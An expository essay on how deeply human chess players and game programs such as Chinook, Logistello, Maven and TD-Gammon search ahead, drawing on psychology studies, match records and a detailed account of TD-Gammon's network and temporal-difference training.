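In *Chess Players' Thinking Revisited*, Gobet (1998) gave one of de Groot's positions to 48 Swiss players, 12 at each of four skill levels. They had up to 30 minutes to choose a move. The table compares this study with de Groot's. Move quality is rated from 0 (losing) to 5 (winning).

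| Group | Positions considered | Different first moves | Mean depth (plies) | Deepest line (plies) | Move quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Groot's grandmasters | 35 | 4.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 | 4.8 |
| De Groot's experts | 31 | 3.4 | 4.8 | 6.6 | 2.6 |
| Swiss masters (2200–2450) | 58 | 3.2 | 5.0 | 9.1 | 4.6 |
| Swiss experts (2000–2200) | 58 | 4.8 | 4.6 | 8.9 | 3.3 |
| Swiss class A (1800–2000) | 57 | 6.5 | 3.7 | 9.0 | 2.3 |
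| Swiss class B (1600–1800) | 34 | 4.8 | 2.9 | 6.1 | 2.5 |

Mean depth rises with skill in the Swiss sample, by about 0.6 ply for every 200 rating points, but the deepest line is a poor guide to skill. The longest line in the study, 23 plies, came from a class A player. Gobet suggests that he couldn't judge the positions he was reaching and kept going until he got to a very simple endgame. The masters looked at half as many first moves as the class A players and tended to re-examine the same move immediately, while class A players switched between moves more often.

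Players reached these depths by following selected lines rather than searching every move. A program that searched five plies without pruning would score about 53 million positions, while the Swiss masters considered 58. The masters looked five plies ahead on average, along a handful of lines, yet their average rating of 2317 was close to the 2300 that Thompson guessed for Belle, which searched eight full plies.

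Players who think aloud can't say everything they think, and a strong player may see a familiar sequence of moves at a glance without mentioning each one. About a tenth of the moves that players mention in such studies are skipped turns, which they imagine for one side to see what a plan would achieve. De Groot didn't report mean depths, so the figures for his players are later estimates, made by dividing the number of positions by the number of lines. Gobet instead averaged the length of the longest branch in each line.

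### Does depth stop growing?

In 1981, Neil Charness had found nearly the same slope as Gobet, about half a ply per 200 rating points, in players rated from 1284 to 2004. He suggested that search depth grows with skill up to a certain level and then stays about the same. This would explain why de Groot, who compared grandmasters with players who were already strong, found so little difference in depth.

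Pertti Saariluoma's 1990 results suggest that the strongest players search less than players somewhat below them. In tactical positions with a ten-minute limit, players rated around 2200 considered 52 positions and looked 5.1 moves ahead on average, while an international master and a grandmaster considered 23 positions and looked 3.6 moves ahead. But the samples are very small, and individuals vary a lot. Among Gobet's 12 masters, the standard deviation of mean depth was 2.3 plies, more than the difference between masters and class B players.

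The same problem affects a case study that otherwise seems ideal. Charness tested one Canadian player twice, nine years apart, while the player's rating rose from 1600 to 2300. Gobet and Charness (2006), in *Expertise in Chess*, report no significant increase in search depth. Gobet's slope would predict an increase of about two plies over 700 points, but with only one player, noise could easily hide a change of this size.

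Connors, Burns and Campitelli (2011), in *Expertise in complex decision making*, repeated de Groot's study with 22 players, including six grandmasters and five international masters. The stronger players searched faster, but the results supported de Groot's overall conclusions.

Guillermo Campitelli and Gobet got a different result in 2004 with much more complicated positions. Stronger players searched considerably deeper in these positions, and Campitelli and Gobet concluded that earlier work had vastly underestimated how far experts can look ahead. De Groot's position was probably too easy to show this. Gobet had already pointed out that a player with enough knowledge could see that White was winning without looking more than nine plies ahead in any line. A grandmaster who recognises that a position is won has no reason to search deeper.

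The think-aloud experiments measured how far players chose to look in a particular position, which is only a lower limit on how far they could have looked. I think the studies' results are best explained if strong players can calculate deeply when they need to, but need to less often than weaker players. We still don't know whether the ability to calculate deeply keeps growing above master level, because no study has tested many grandmasters on positions of varying difficulty.

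### Recognition and time pressure

If strong players don't search much more than others, the usual explanation for their better moves is pattern recognition. In a theory that Gobet developed with Herbert Simon, players store thousands of familiar arrangements of pieces, together with associated moves, plans and judgements. They use these patterns to choose which moves to consider and to judge the resulting positions. Knowing which moves to consider makes it easier to search deeply, but being able to judge the resulting positions makes deep search less necessary, so it isn't obvious whether players should search more or less deeply as they improve.

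Gobet tried to separate search from recognition with his Swiss data. A player's rating explained 29% of the variation in the quality of the chosen move. After he removed the effect of mean depth, deepest line and number of positions, it still explained 18%. So something besides search matters, although he didn't measure recognition directly.

Another way to test the value of search is to reduce the time available for it. *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) looked at games in which Kasparov played several masters and grandmasters at once. He had much less time per move than usual, yet he still played well enough to rank among the six or so best players in the world. Gobet and Simon took this as evidence that his skill depended mostly on recognition. But having less time did make his play weaker and less consistent than in normal games.

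In 2003, Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst used a larger set of games to compare how often world-class grandmasters blundered in classical games, with about three minutes per move, and in rapid games, with less than 30 seconds. The rate rose from 5.02 blunders per 1,000 moves in classical games to 6.85 in rapid games. Chabris and Hearst saw this as evidence that search matters. Gobet, in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, replied that the same data support pattern recognition, because the blunder rate rose so little when players lost five-sixths of their thinking time.

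The blunder rate rose by more than a third, but that is only one extra blunder in about 550 moves. At 38 moves per game, the average that Gobet and Charness give for masters, a player would make one more blunder every 14 games. If each one turned a draw into a loss, the player would lose around 25 rating points. The real loss is probably larger, since a player in a hurry also makes many small mistakes that don't count as blunders. With the same cut in time, a program would lose about one ply if each ply multiplies its work by six, and a ply was worth 84 to 169 points at Fritz's depths. These numbers measure different things, so they can't show that people depend less on search than programs do. But they make it hard to believe that grandmasters get most of their strength from the last two and a half minutes of thinking.

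### Planning depth in a simpler game

van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, avoided the problem of asking people what they were thinking. They used a game in which two players take turns to place pieces on a board of four by nine squares, and the first to get four in a row wins. It is simple enough to model but still has about 12 million billion positions.

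Their model scores a position by counting features such as three pieces in a row with a gap. It builds a search tree by repeatedly extending the line that looks best for both players, and drops moves that look poor. Its errors come from random noise in the scores and from leaving out some of the features on the board for each move. The researchers adjusted these settings to match a given person's moves as closely as possible. Planning depth is the length of the best line in the fitted model's search tree.

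In one experiment, 30 people played against the computer over five sessions. Their planning depth rose by about a quarter of a ply per session, or one ply in all, and their strength rose by 90 Elo points. Deeper planning accounts for 36 of these points in the model, and overlooking fewer features accounts for 46. Their judgement of positions, as measured by the weights they gave to the features, didn't improve. The researchers then studied 1,000 people who had each played at least 100 games on a phone app. These players also came to plan deeper and overlook fewer features. Their judgement improved too, perhaps because it was worse to begin with than that of the laboratory players.

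Searching deeper did not always help. Another 30 people played with a limit of 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. They planned roughly 0.6 ply further ahead with the longest limit than with the shortest, but they didn't play any better. According to the model, they also overlooked more features when they had 20 seconds, which cancelled out the benefit of the extra depth.

In *Searching for answers*, Gobet and Waters (2023) welcomed the study as a contribution to the debate about recognition and search. The study challenges de Groot less than its title may suggest. The players had about 100 games of experience, while few people become chess masters with less than 1,000 hours of serious study. Charness would also have expected search depth to increase at this early stage. In a new game, nobody has had years to learn the patterns that might make a deep search unnecessary.

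The model fits most people best with a planning depth of four to six plies, which is more than the participants thought they were looking ahead and more than earlier studies had found. Van Opheusden and colleagues give two reasons why this figure may be too high. Noise builds up along each line, so the model plans later moves less precisely than the first few. The model also stops searching at random, often long after its choice of move has settled, when a person would probably have already played. A player whose moves are best matched by a five-ply model may therefore have seen only the first two or three plies clearly.

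## How much search did programs for other games need?

Chess and backgammon differ in too many ways for two programs to show which difference affects the search depth needed. Backgammon has dice and more than ten times as many continuations per ply as chess, and either could be why TD-Gammon needed so little depth. Programs also caught up with the best human players at checkers, Othello and Scrabble during the 1990s, and at Go in 2016.

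### Checkers

Captures are compulsory in checkers, so a player often has only one or two legal moves. The usual estimate of the branching factor is about 2.8. With perfectly ordered alpha-beta, each extra ply multiplies the work by about 1.7 (√2.8), compared with 5.9 in chess. A computer a thousand times faster could search about 13 plies deeper in checkers, but fewer than four plies deeper in chess.

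Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues at the University of Alberta started work on their checkers program, Chinook, in 1989. Schaeffer and Lake (1996) report in *Solving the Game of Checkers* that Chinook searched to an average minimum depth of 19 plies at tournament speed, and that its main lines often reached 30 or more.

Chinook's search was not enough to beat the world champion, Marion Tinsley, in 1992. Tinsley, who had lost only five games since 1950, won four games, lost two and drew 33. In *A Re-examination of Brute-Force Search* (1993), Schaeffer, Lu and colleagues concluded that brute force alone would not beat human champions at checkers. Searching deeper might not have changed the result, because three of Chinook's losses came from mistakes in the opening and the fourth was a forfeit in a drawn position. Tinsley could also correctly analyse some positions that would take a program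 more than 60 plies to solve.

For the 1994 rematch, faster hardware added at least two plies to Chinook's search, although later accounts still give the depth as 19. The team's experiments suggested that Chinook had little more to gain from searching deeper, so they worked mainly on its knowledge. They gave it twelve times as much opening analysis and fixed errors in its evaluation function, which added up about 25 features with hand-tuned weights. They found that about half of its serious misjudgements involved one trick, in which a player gives up a checker to capture two. The team computed in advance whether the trick succeeds in each of eight million patterns and stored the answers in a one-megabyte table. When the table showed that the trick would work, Chinook searched that line further. Together with two simpler patterns, the table removed about three-quarters of the major errors.

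Chinook also had endgame databases, which the team built by working backwards from finished games. By 1996 they gave the result with best play for all 444 billion positions with eight or fewer pieces. When a line reached one of these positions, Chinook no longer had to estimate its value. Because captures are compulsory, lines could reach the databases quickly, and the team proved a win in a position with 22 pieces still on the board. The depth figure therefore understates how far ahead Chinook looked, since a 19-ply line that ended in the databases accounted for play to the end of the game.

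The rematch didn't settle who was stronger, because Tinsley withdrew in ill health after six draws and gave up the title to Chinook. Chinook's wider record is better evidence of its strength. By 1996 it had lost only one of its last 242 games against the strongest players, most of them grandmasters.

### Othello

In Othello, players take turns to place a disc and flip any opposing discs they have trapped in a line. Michael Buro's program Logistello beat the world champion, Takeshi Murakami, 6–0 in August 1997, three months after Deep Blue's victory. Over the six games, it finished with a total of 264 discs to Murakami's 120.

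*Frequently asked questions about the match*, a web page from the time, gives about ten legal moves for a typical Othello position and a game length of 60 plies. It gives a search depth of "about 13+" plies before extensions for both Logistello and Deep Blue. Logistello reached this depth on an ordinary PC, searching about 160,000 positions a second. *LOGISTELLO* (Buro 2002) reports that, with 30 minutes per player, the program searched 10 to 15 plies full-width and 18 to 23 plies on selected lines.

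Logistello reached the greater depths by using shallow searches to predict the results of deeper ones. Buro explains the method in Hirsh's *Playing with AI* (1999), a collection of essays by game programmers. He compared the two kinds of search on many positions and fitted a straight line:

deep score = a × shallow score + b + error.

The program first runs a shallow search and uses its score to predict the result of a deep search. It skips the deep search if the predicted score falls far enough outside the range that could affect the choice of move. In the first version, a four-ply search predicted the result of an eight-ply one, and the threshold was 1.5 standard deviations of the prediction error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a skipped search would have mattered at most about 7% of the time. This version won 74% of 70 games against plain alpha-beta. A later version, which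 could use a five-ply search to avoid a 17-ply one, searched five to seven plies further on selected lines and won about 80%.

An Othello board fills up as the game goes on, so with 22 to 26 empty squares left, Logistello could search to the end and determine the winner. It played more than the last third of the game this way and therefore didn't need endgame tables like Chinook's.

Before that, Logistello relied on an evaluation function with about 1.2 million weights for patterns of discs along edges, diagonals and corners. Buro fitted the weights automatically to millions of positions. Before the match, he tested Logistello against Bill, one of the best Othello programs of the 1980s. Bill searched eight or nine plies but was only about as strong as Logistello searching three, so Logistello's better evaluation made up for searching five or six fewer plies. Buro considered three-ply Logistello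 mediocre by the human standards of 1997, which suggests that it still needed to search more than three plies to beat Murakami. Looking ahead is also unusually hard for people in Othello, because one move can change much of the board.

### Scrabble

Scrabble players draw letter tiles at random from a bag and can't see each other's racks. A position has more than 700 legal plays on average, and a player with both blank tiles may have over 5,000. *The World's Fastest Scrabble*, by Appel and Jacobson, describes a program that people rarely beat, even though its only strategy is to make the highest-scoring play.

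Brian Sheppard created the Scrabble program Maven in 1986. It rated a play by adding the play's score to a value for the tiles left on the rack. Sheppard mostly ignored the play's effect on the board, because both players can use any opening it creates. Maven learned the tile values by playing itself, and according to Sheppard, a single day of training took it from no knowledge to a level above the human champions of the time. In December 1986 it won eight of its ten games in a strong tournament and finished second on a tie-break. It was then choosing its ordinary moves with a one-ply search.

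By the mid-1990s, Maven was also using simulations. It picked 20 to 30 promising plays, dealt random tiles to the opponent and played a few turns ahead, using its evaluation function to choose each move. It typically ran about 1,000 trials, then made the play with the best average result. Each trial lasted two to four plies, according to *Scrabble*, a description from the University of Alberta. Other accounts give two or three, which may partly depend on whether they count the play under consideration. A thousand three-ply trials involve only about 3,000 plays. A full-width search to the same depth, with 700 choices at each turn, would have to consider 343 million lines, even before allowing for the different tiles that players might draw.

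Sheppard saw little reason to simulate further ahead. Players replace their tiles so quickly that a play's effects soon fade, and longer simulations take more time and give noisier results.

Maven needed deeper search in the endgame. Once the bag is empty, each player can work out the other's tiles, and no more luck is involved. Maven's one-ply evaluation made serious mistakes at this stage, such as failing to block a good spot for the opponent. Some endgames last 14 plies, because a player stuck with the Q may do best to play one tile at a time. With about 200 legal moves at the start and time to examine only 120 positions, Maven couldn't use alpha-beta. Sheppard adapted B*, an algorithm that estimates the best and worst possible result of each move and searches until one move's worst result is at least as good as the best result of any other.

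The Scrabble program Maven lost two games to Adam Logan, one of North America's best players, in 1997. The next year it beat the world champion and runner-up, who played as a team, 6–3, and then beat Logan 9–5. A program only as strong as Logan would win at least nine of 14 games about one time in five, so the second Logan match is weak evidence that Maven was the better player.

More recent programs give a better idea of how much simulation helps. In *Beyond Leave Tables* (2025), on Cesar's Blog, a Scrabble programmer describes HastyBot, which considers only the score of each play and the value of the remaining tiles. The programmer thinks perhaps a few dozen people in the world could beat it over 100 games. BestBot, which simulates about five plies ahead and solves endgames exactly, wins 59% to 60% of its games against HastyBot. This is a difference of about 65 Elo points, though luck keeps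 such differences small in Scrabble, where even the best human player loses a quarter of the time. Some of BestBot's advantage comes from its better endgame play rather than from simulation.

### Go before deep networks

On Go's 19 × 19 board, a player usually has about 250 legal moves. Deep Blue could search 22.7 billion positions in three minutes, which would have been enough for eight plies of Go with perfectly ordered alpha-beta. Go games often last more than 200 plies, but eight is still several times deeper than TD-Gammon searched, and backgammon has an even larger branching factor. The number of moves therefore can't be the only reason full-width search failed in Go.

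Go programs also had no fast and reliable way to evaluate positions. A chess program can get a useful estimate by counting pieces. In Go, all stones are alike, and the value of a group depends on whether it will survive, which may take a long fight to decide. *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction* (2015) points out that a single stone can change the evaluation drastically. In 1999 Buro wrote that amateurs could still beat the best Go programs easily.

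Random playouts offered a way around this problem. A program plays random moves until the game is over, when it can simply count the score, and it uses the share of wins as its evaluation. One playout says almost nothing, but after 10,000 the standard error is at most half a percentage point. The trouble is that this measures how well random players would do from the position. *Monte Carlo Go* describes an early program that used random games and knew nothing about Go except the rules. It played at about 25 kyu on a small 9 × 9 board, which is a beginner's level. (Kyu ranks count down to 1 as players improve, and dan ranks then count up from 1.)

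Monte Carlo tree search, introduced in 2006, made much better use of playouts. Early versions worked much like AlphaZero's search, but they used playouts instead of a value network and had no policy network to suggest moves. As the search concentrates on moves that do well for the player making them, play near the root becomes less random, and the averages increasingly reflect good replies.

MoGo added two improvements to this method and became the first program to reach dan level on the 9 × 9 board (Gelly and Silver, 2011, *Monte-Carlo tree search and rapid action value estimation in computer Go*). *The grand challenge of computer Go* (Gelly, Kocsis and colleagues, 2012) reported that programs of this kind were beginning to challenge top professionals, but *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (2014) rated the best programs as very strong amateurs. Games from 2012 support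 the lower rating, since the program Zen beat the professional Takemiya Masaki twice but only with head starts of five and four stones. Plaat recounts that programs stayed around strong amateur level for years, until AlphaGo combined tree search with deep networks and beat the top professional Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016.

### The games compared

| Game | Branching factor | Chance | Program and year | Depth when it matched the best humans |
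|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | about 3 | no | Chinook, 1994 | at least 19 plies on average, plus endgame databases |
| Othello | about 10 | no | Logistello, 1997 | 10–15 plies full-width, 18–23 on selected lines |
| Chess | about 35 | no | Deep Blue, 1997 | 12.2 plies full-width, much more on selected lines |
| Go | about 250 | no | AlphaGo, 2016 | no fixed depth (MCTS) |
| Backgammon | about 400 | dice | TD-Gammon, early 1990s | 1–2 plies |
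| Scrabble | over 700, before tile draws | tile draws | Maven, by 1998 | 1 ply, plus simulations of about 2–4 plies |

The depths for checkers, Othello and chess are roughly comparable, since all three programs used alpha-beta and searched some lines further. Maven's three-ply simulations sampled only a few continuations, so they covered much less than a three-ply full-width search. The years are also approximate. Chinook won its title because Tinsley withdrew, and Maven may have matched the best players long before 1998.

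In the three games whose programs used alpha-beta search, search depth depended partly on hardware speed. Deep Blue searched almost 800 times as many positions a second as Logistello but reached a similar depth, because each extra ply adds more positions in chess than in Othello. At Logistello's speed, even a chess search with perfect move ordering would have completed only about eight plies in three minutes.

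A low branching factor makes deep search possible, but it doesn't show that a program needs it. To find the depth needed, someone would have had to reduce each program's search until the champion scored evenly against it. Logistello won every game against Murakami, so it could probably have searched less and still matched him. Buro's test with Bill suggests only that three plies would have been too few.

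Like backgammon, Scrabble is a game of chance in which a program reached championship level with very little look-ahead. But both games also have hundreds of continuations per ply, so they alone can't separate the effect of chance from that of the branching factor. Go has a similarly large branching factor without chance, and no program with a shallow search and a handmade evaluation function came close to the best Go players. Endgames played by the Scrabble program Maven are perhaps a better comparison, because they come from the same game. Maven still had about 200 legal moves, but a one-ply search was no longer enough once the tile draws stopped.

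## How did TD-Gammon approach the best players while looking so few moves ahead?

Backgammon programmers gave up on deep search long before TD-Gammon. In 1974 Hans Berliner of Carnegie Mellon University was studying evaluation functions, and in chess he couldn't tell whether a program had chosen a good move because of its evaluation or had just happened to find it while searching. Backgammon suited him much better because it has about 400 continuations per ply, too many to search deeply.

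In backgammon, the players roll two dice to move their 15 checkers in opposite directions along a track of 24 points. The first to take all their checkers off the board wins. A player who lands on a lone opposing checker, called a blot, hits it and sends it back to the start. Two or more checkers on a point are safe because the opponent can't land there.

Berliner's program, BKG, scored a position by adding up features such as the strength of a blockade, each multiplied by a coefficient that changed gradually as the game went on. In older versions the score could jump at certain boundaries, and the program would rush across a boundary or put off crossing it, often to its disadvantage. The smoother version won about 61% of the points against the best older one.

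In July 1979 BKG beat the new world champion, Luigi Villa, 7–1 in a match for $5,000. Berliner (1980), in *Backgammon Computer Program Beats World Champion*, says that the program did "essentially no searching". He also says that the match proved little, because it lasted only five games, BKG had the better dice, and a good intermediate player would win a match that short against a world-class opponent about one time in three. Berliner later gave BKG the 80 positions in which Villa had a choice of moves, and it chose the same move as Villa in 51 of them. In the other 29, he judged BKG's choice clearly better once and clearly worse seven times.

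Tesauro's first strong program, Neurogammon, replaced the hand-tuned formula with a neural network. He trained it on a database of recorded expert games, and it convincingly won the backgammon event at the 1989 Computer Olympiad, playing at a strong intermediate level. But a program that copies experts also copies their mistakes. Tesauro points out in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (1995) that experts had reversed many of their firmest beliefs about backgammon over the previous 20 years. With TD-Gammon, he tried to train a program without expert examples.

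### What the network takes in and gives out

The first TD-Gammon network had 198 inputs. *Applications and Case Studies*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, explains what each one does. Four inputs describe White's checkers on each of the 24 points, and another four describe Black's, which makes 192. If a point holds n checkers of one colour, the four inputs are:

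- 1 if n is exactly one, otherwise 0
- 1 if n is two or more, otherwise 0
- 1 if n is exactly three, otherwise 0
- (n − 3)/2 if n is more than three, otherwise 0

A point with five checkers therefore appears as 0, 1, 0, 1. Separate inputs for one checker and for two make sense because a lone checker, called a blot, is a weakness and a pair is a strength, so a plain count would be misleading. The last six inputs give the number of checkers each side has on the bar (where hit checkers wait), the number each side has taken off, and whose turn it is.

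The inputs feed a layer of hidden units. Each hidden unit multiplies every input by a weight, adds the results to get a total x, and outputs 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which lies between 0 and 1. A total of 0 gives 0.5, and a total of 2 gives 0.88. The output units do the same with the values from the hidden units. A network with 40 hidden units has roughly 8,000 weights, which store everything it learns about backgammon.

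There are four outputs, which estimate the probabilities that White wins an ordinary game, White wins a gammon, Black wins an ordinary game and Black wins a gammon. Tesauro left out the triple-value backgammon because it is so rare. If the estimates are p1 to p4 in that order, White's expected payoff is

p1 + 2·p2 − p3 − 2·p4.

With estimates of 0.45, 0.10, 0.35 and 0.10, for example, White's equity is 0.45 + 0.20 − 0.35 − 0.20 = +0.10 points. Tesauro left the doubling cube out of training and added it afterwards by feeding the network's estimates into a doubling formula from the 1970s.

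### Learning from the next position

Learning from complete games is difficult because a win doesn't show which of the 25 or 30 moves were good. Temporal-difference learning, which Sutton developed, avoids this problem by using the network's later estimates to correct its earlier ones. If White's chances look much better after a turn than before it, the earlier estimate was probably too low, and the program can raise it without waiting for the end of the game.

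The version that Tesauro used, TD(λ), changes the weights after every ply by

w(t+1) − w(t) = α · (Y(t+1) − Y(t)) · Σ λ^(t−k) · ∇Y(k), summed over k from 1 to t.

Here w(t) is the list of weights after t positions, and Y(t) is the network's estimate for position t. The difference Y(t+1) − Y(t) is the error, or how far the estimate moved in one ply. The gradient ∇Y(k) lists how much the estimate for position k would change for a small change in each weight. The learning rate α sets the size of the correction. The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, determines how strongly the error is used to correct estimates for earlier positions. At λ = 0, the program corrects only the latest estimate, and at λ = 1, it also corrects all the earlier ones at full strength. With four outputs, the program adds up the weight changes calculated for each output.

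Tesauro (1992), in *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, used α = 0.1 and λ = 0.7. Take one output, the probability that White wins, and one weight, currently 0.500. The estimate for the third position is 0.55. White then hits a blot, and the estimate for the fourth position is 0.65, so the error is 0.10. Suppose the gradients for this weight are 0.20 at the third position and 0.10 at each of the first two. The sum is then

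0.20 + 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.49 × 0.10 = 0.319,

and the weight changes by 0.1 × 0.10 × 0.319, or about 0.003, to 0.503. With λ = 0, the change would have been 0.002. On its own this is a tiny correction, but the program adjusts thousands of weights at the same time and repeats the process after every ply.

At the end of the game, the actual result replaces the next estimate. If White wins and the last estimate was 0.90, the error is 1 − 0.90 = 0.10. The result is the only outside information in this process. Its influence spreads backwards over many games, as estimates for late positions become accurate and then serve as targets for earlier ones. At λ = 0.7, an error affects the estimate from ten plies earlier less than 3% as strongly as it affects the latest one. Tesauro found that smaller values of λ worked about as well, and later versions used 0, which halved the computation.

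### Starting from random play

During training, TD-Gammon played both sides of every game. At each turn it scored all the legal plays with the current network and made the one with the best expected payoff for the side to move. The weights started out random, so the first games were played badly and could last several thousand plies, compared with 50 to 60 in a game between people.

There was no good reason to expect this to work. Mathematicians had proved that TD(λ) reaches the right answer, but only for much simpler, linear networks that predict the results of a fixed process. TD-Gammon's network chose the moves, so the process changed whenever the network did. Tesauro thought the network might settle into a bad strategy that looked fine in games against itself, and he ran the full-game experiment mainly as a baseline for more sensible methods.

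In the first few thousand games, the networks learned to hit blots, avoid leaving their own, and occupy useful points. More sophisticated ideas appeared after several tens of thousands of games. The largest of these early networks, with 40 hidden units, trained for 200,000 games, which took two weeks on an IBM workstation. Tesauro's rough explanation for needing so many games was that each game gives one or two bits of information, so a network with several thousand weights, each needing four to eight bits of precision, would need tens of thousands of games to set them.

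He measured the result against Gammontool, a Sun Microsystems program that was typical of commercial software. Beginners beat it about 40% of the time, decent intermediate players 60% and experts 75%. The random networks won 1% of their games. After training, the best one won 66.2%, and over 10,000 games it broke even with Neurogammon.

Tesauro also trained networks with the same inputs on more than 15,000 positions in which he had marked the best move himself. These expert-trained networks matched his choices on separate test positions more often than the self-taught networks did, but the best of them won only 59.4% against Gammontool and lost to the best self-taught network by 55% to 45%. The expert-trained networks tended to play slow blocking games, as human experts did, and often ended up in complicated positions they couldn't evaluate. The self-taught network tended to run and attack,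 and it had learned to handle the positions this style produced, which seems to be an advantage of learning from its own games.

The network learned some easily recognisable ideas that nobody had programmed into it. Tesauro looked at the weights of two hidden units and found that one roughly measured who was ahead in the race, while the other responded to conditions that favour an attack, such as blots in the opponent's position and opposing checkers on the bar. Boyan (1992) confirmed Tesauro's results with a separate implementation written for a master's thesis, so the success didn't depend on a quirk of the original program.

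### How much did the hand-made features add?

TD-Gammon 1.0, the version that approached the best human players, relied partly on human knowledge. Tesauro added Neurogammon's hand-made features to its inputs, including measures of blockade strength and of the chance that a blot would be hit. He still trained the network only by self-play, without telling it which moves to make.

This network won 73% against Gammontool and nearly 60% against Neurogammon, according to Tesauro's conference version of *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*. But it had 80 hidden units and trained for more than 300,000 games, while the best network without features had 40 hidden units and trained for 200,000 games. Larger networks and longer training had both helped before, so the features probably account for only part of the gain. The network had over 25,000 weights, which implies that the features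 added about a hundred inputs.

Training TD-Gammon took little computation by the standards of chess hardware. Version 2.1 played 1.5 million games against itself. At about 55 plies per game and 20 legal plays per roll, that is about 1.7 billion evaluations in all. Deep Blue searched more than 13 times as many positions for a single three-minute move. The work per position was of a similar order, since TD-Gammon did about 25,000 multiplications per position and Deep Blue's chip did the equivalent of up to 40,000 instructions.

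### Choosing a move

At one ply, the program chooses moves as it did in training, by making the play with the highest equity. *Woolsey-Bagai Match*, a 1994 match that the experts Kit Woolsey and Jeremy Bagai annotated with TD-Gammon's help, includes the program's estimates for an opening roll of 3-2:

| Play | TD-Gammon's equity |
|---|---|
| 24/21, 13/11 | +0.014 |
| 24/22, 13/10 | −0.003 |
| 13/11, 13/10 | −0.004 |

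The notation 24/21 means moving a checker from the 24-point to the 21-point, and players count the points from their own end of the board. The two best plays differ by 0.017 points in equity, yet TD-Gammon's estimates were commonly off by 0.1 or more. It could still choose well because its errors for similar positions were similar and mostly cancelled out when it compared plays.

Versions 2.0 and 2.1 added a second ply. They kept the four or five plays that scored best at one ply, then used expectimax to average each play's score over the opponent's 21 possible rolls, assuming the opponent makes the best reply to each. Each of the 15 non-double rolls counts twice as much as each of the six doubles because it can come up in two ways. With five candidate plays and 20 replies per roll, this takes about 2,100 extra evaluations, compared with 8,400 for searching every play.

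Suppose a safe play is worth +0.10, and a bolder play leaves a blot that the opponent can hit with any roll containing a 1, which is 11 rolls out of 36. The bolder play is worth −0.50 if the blot is hit and +0.30 otherwise, so its average value is (11 × −0.50 + 25 × 0.30)/36, or about +0.06, and a two-ply search would reject it. At one ply, the network has to estimate the same risk from the position itself. If it scored the bolder play at +0.12, the program would make a small mistake by choosing it.

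Versions 3.0 and 3.1 searched a third ply, the program's own next roll and play, again only for selected candidates. If a program keeps five candidates and assumes one reply to each roll, it has 105 positions to extend, each with about 420 combinations of roll and play. That makes roughly 46,000 evaluations, more than 20 times as many as at two plies. The program did not use deeper search in training, where it played every game at one ply.

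### The matches against people

Between 1991 and 1998, TD-Gammon played some of the best players in the world. They included Bill Robertie, who had twice been world champion; Paul Magriel, another former champion; and Malcolm Davis, then rated 11th in the world.

Luck makes these results hard to interpret. Bower (2001), in *Quantifying Backgammon Skill*, puts the standard deviation of the total score over N games played for points at about 3√N. The last column of the table applies that formula to each match.

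| Version | Depth | Training games | Opponents | Games | Result in points | One standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (1991) | 1 ply | 300,000 | Robertie, Magriel, Davis | 51 | −13 | 21 |
| 2.0 (1992) | 2 plies | 800,000 | Several top players | 38 | −7 | 18 |
| 2.1 (1993) | 2 plies | 1.5 million | Robertie | 40 | −1 | 19 |
| 3.0 (1995) | 3 plies | 1.5 million | Neil Kazaross | 20 | +6 | 13 |
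| 3.1 (1998) | 3 plies | over 6 million | Davis | 100 | −8 | 30 |

The 40-game match against Robertie, the usual evidence that TD-Gammon had nearly caught up, was too short to show how close the two were. Robertie trailed until the last game and won by one point, but the standard deviation of the 40-game total was 19 points. With 95% confidence, the program's true average was between a loss of 0.96 points per game and a gain of 0.91.

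That range is wide enough to include much weaker programs. Robertie estimated that BKG would have lost 0.3 to 0.4 points per game against world-class players, or 12 to 16 points over 40 games. So a program no better than BKG could have matched TD-Gammon's result with only slightly better luck than average.

The apparent progress from version 1.0 to version 2.1 could also be chance. The loss per game shrank from 0.25 points to 0.03, but the standard deviation of that difference is about 0.63. Over all five matches, TD-Gammon lost 23 points in 249 games, which puts its true average somewhere between −0.47 and +0.28 points per game. Even the low end of that range is better than the results of the ordinary commercial programs of the time, which lost well over a point per game to the best players.

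A single game can decide a long match. In 1998, TD-Gammon made a bad double against Davis, lost a gammon and gave up 32 points in one game. Without that game, it would have finished 24 points ahead. Even 300 games may be too few to show which player is stronger. In 1997 Jellyfish, a commercial program built on the same ideas, played 300 games against each of two leading players. It beat one by 58 points and lost to the other by 58.

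### Judging the moves instead of the scores

From studying how version 2.1 played, Robertie estimated that it was within a few hundredths of a point per game of the best human players. Matches alone could not have shown this, because measuring an average to within 0.03 points with 95% confidence would take nearly 40,000 games.

Robertie also expected TD-Gammon to be the favourite against anybody in a long session, because it didn't get tired or careless. His opinion should be treated with some caution, since Bower describes him as one of the program's biggest fans. But he wasn't impressed by every neural network, and wrote in 1995 that the first version of Jellyfish was weaker than TD-Gammon and not a world-class opponent.

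Woolsey, then one of the top five players in the world, studied dozens of TD-Gammon's games and checked the difficult decisions with rollouts. He concluded that its positional judgment was "far better than mine" and that he had a definite advantage only in small technical areas. His analysis is stronger evidence than the match scores because a rollout plays the game out thousands of times after each candidate move. It can therefore detect a difference of a few hundredths of a point, and lucky rolls in the original game don't affect the result.

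Rollouts of the match games also showed TD-Gammon playing better than its opponents. In the 40 games against Robertie, TD-Gammon lost 0.163 points per game through inferior moves, and Robertie lost 0.188. Most of the program's advantage came from doubling, where it lost 0.013 points per game through errors and Robertie lost 0.081. In the 100-game match that version 3.1 lost to Davis, the program lost 0.050 points per game through bad moves, and Davis lost 0.183. On moves alone, TD-Gammon should have won that match by about 13 points. It lost by 8, a difference of 21 points that is well within the range of ordinary luck.

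In *Programming backgammon using self-teaching neural nets* (2002), Tesauro concluded that TD-Gammon's judgment rivalled that of human experts without look-ahead, and that with shallow look-ahead the program surpassed even the best human players. Sutton and Barto report that in Tesauro's rollouts, version 3.1 had a "lopsided advantage" in moving checkers and a "slight edge" in doubling.

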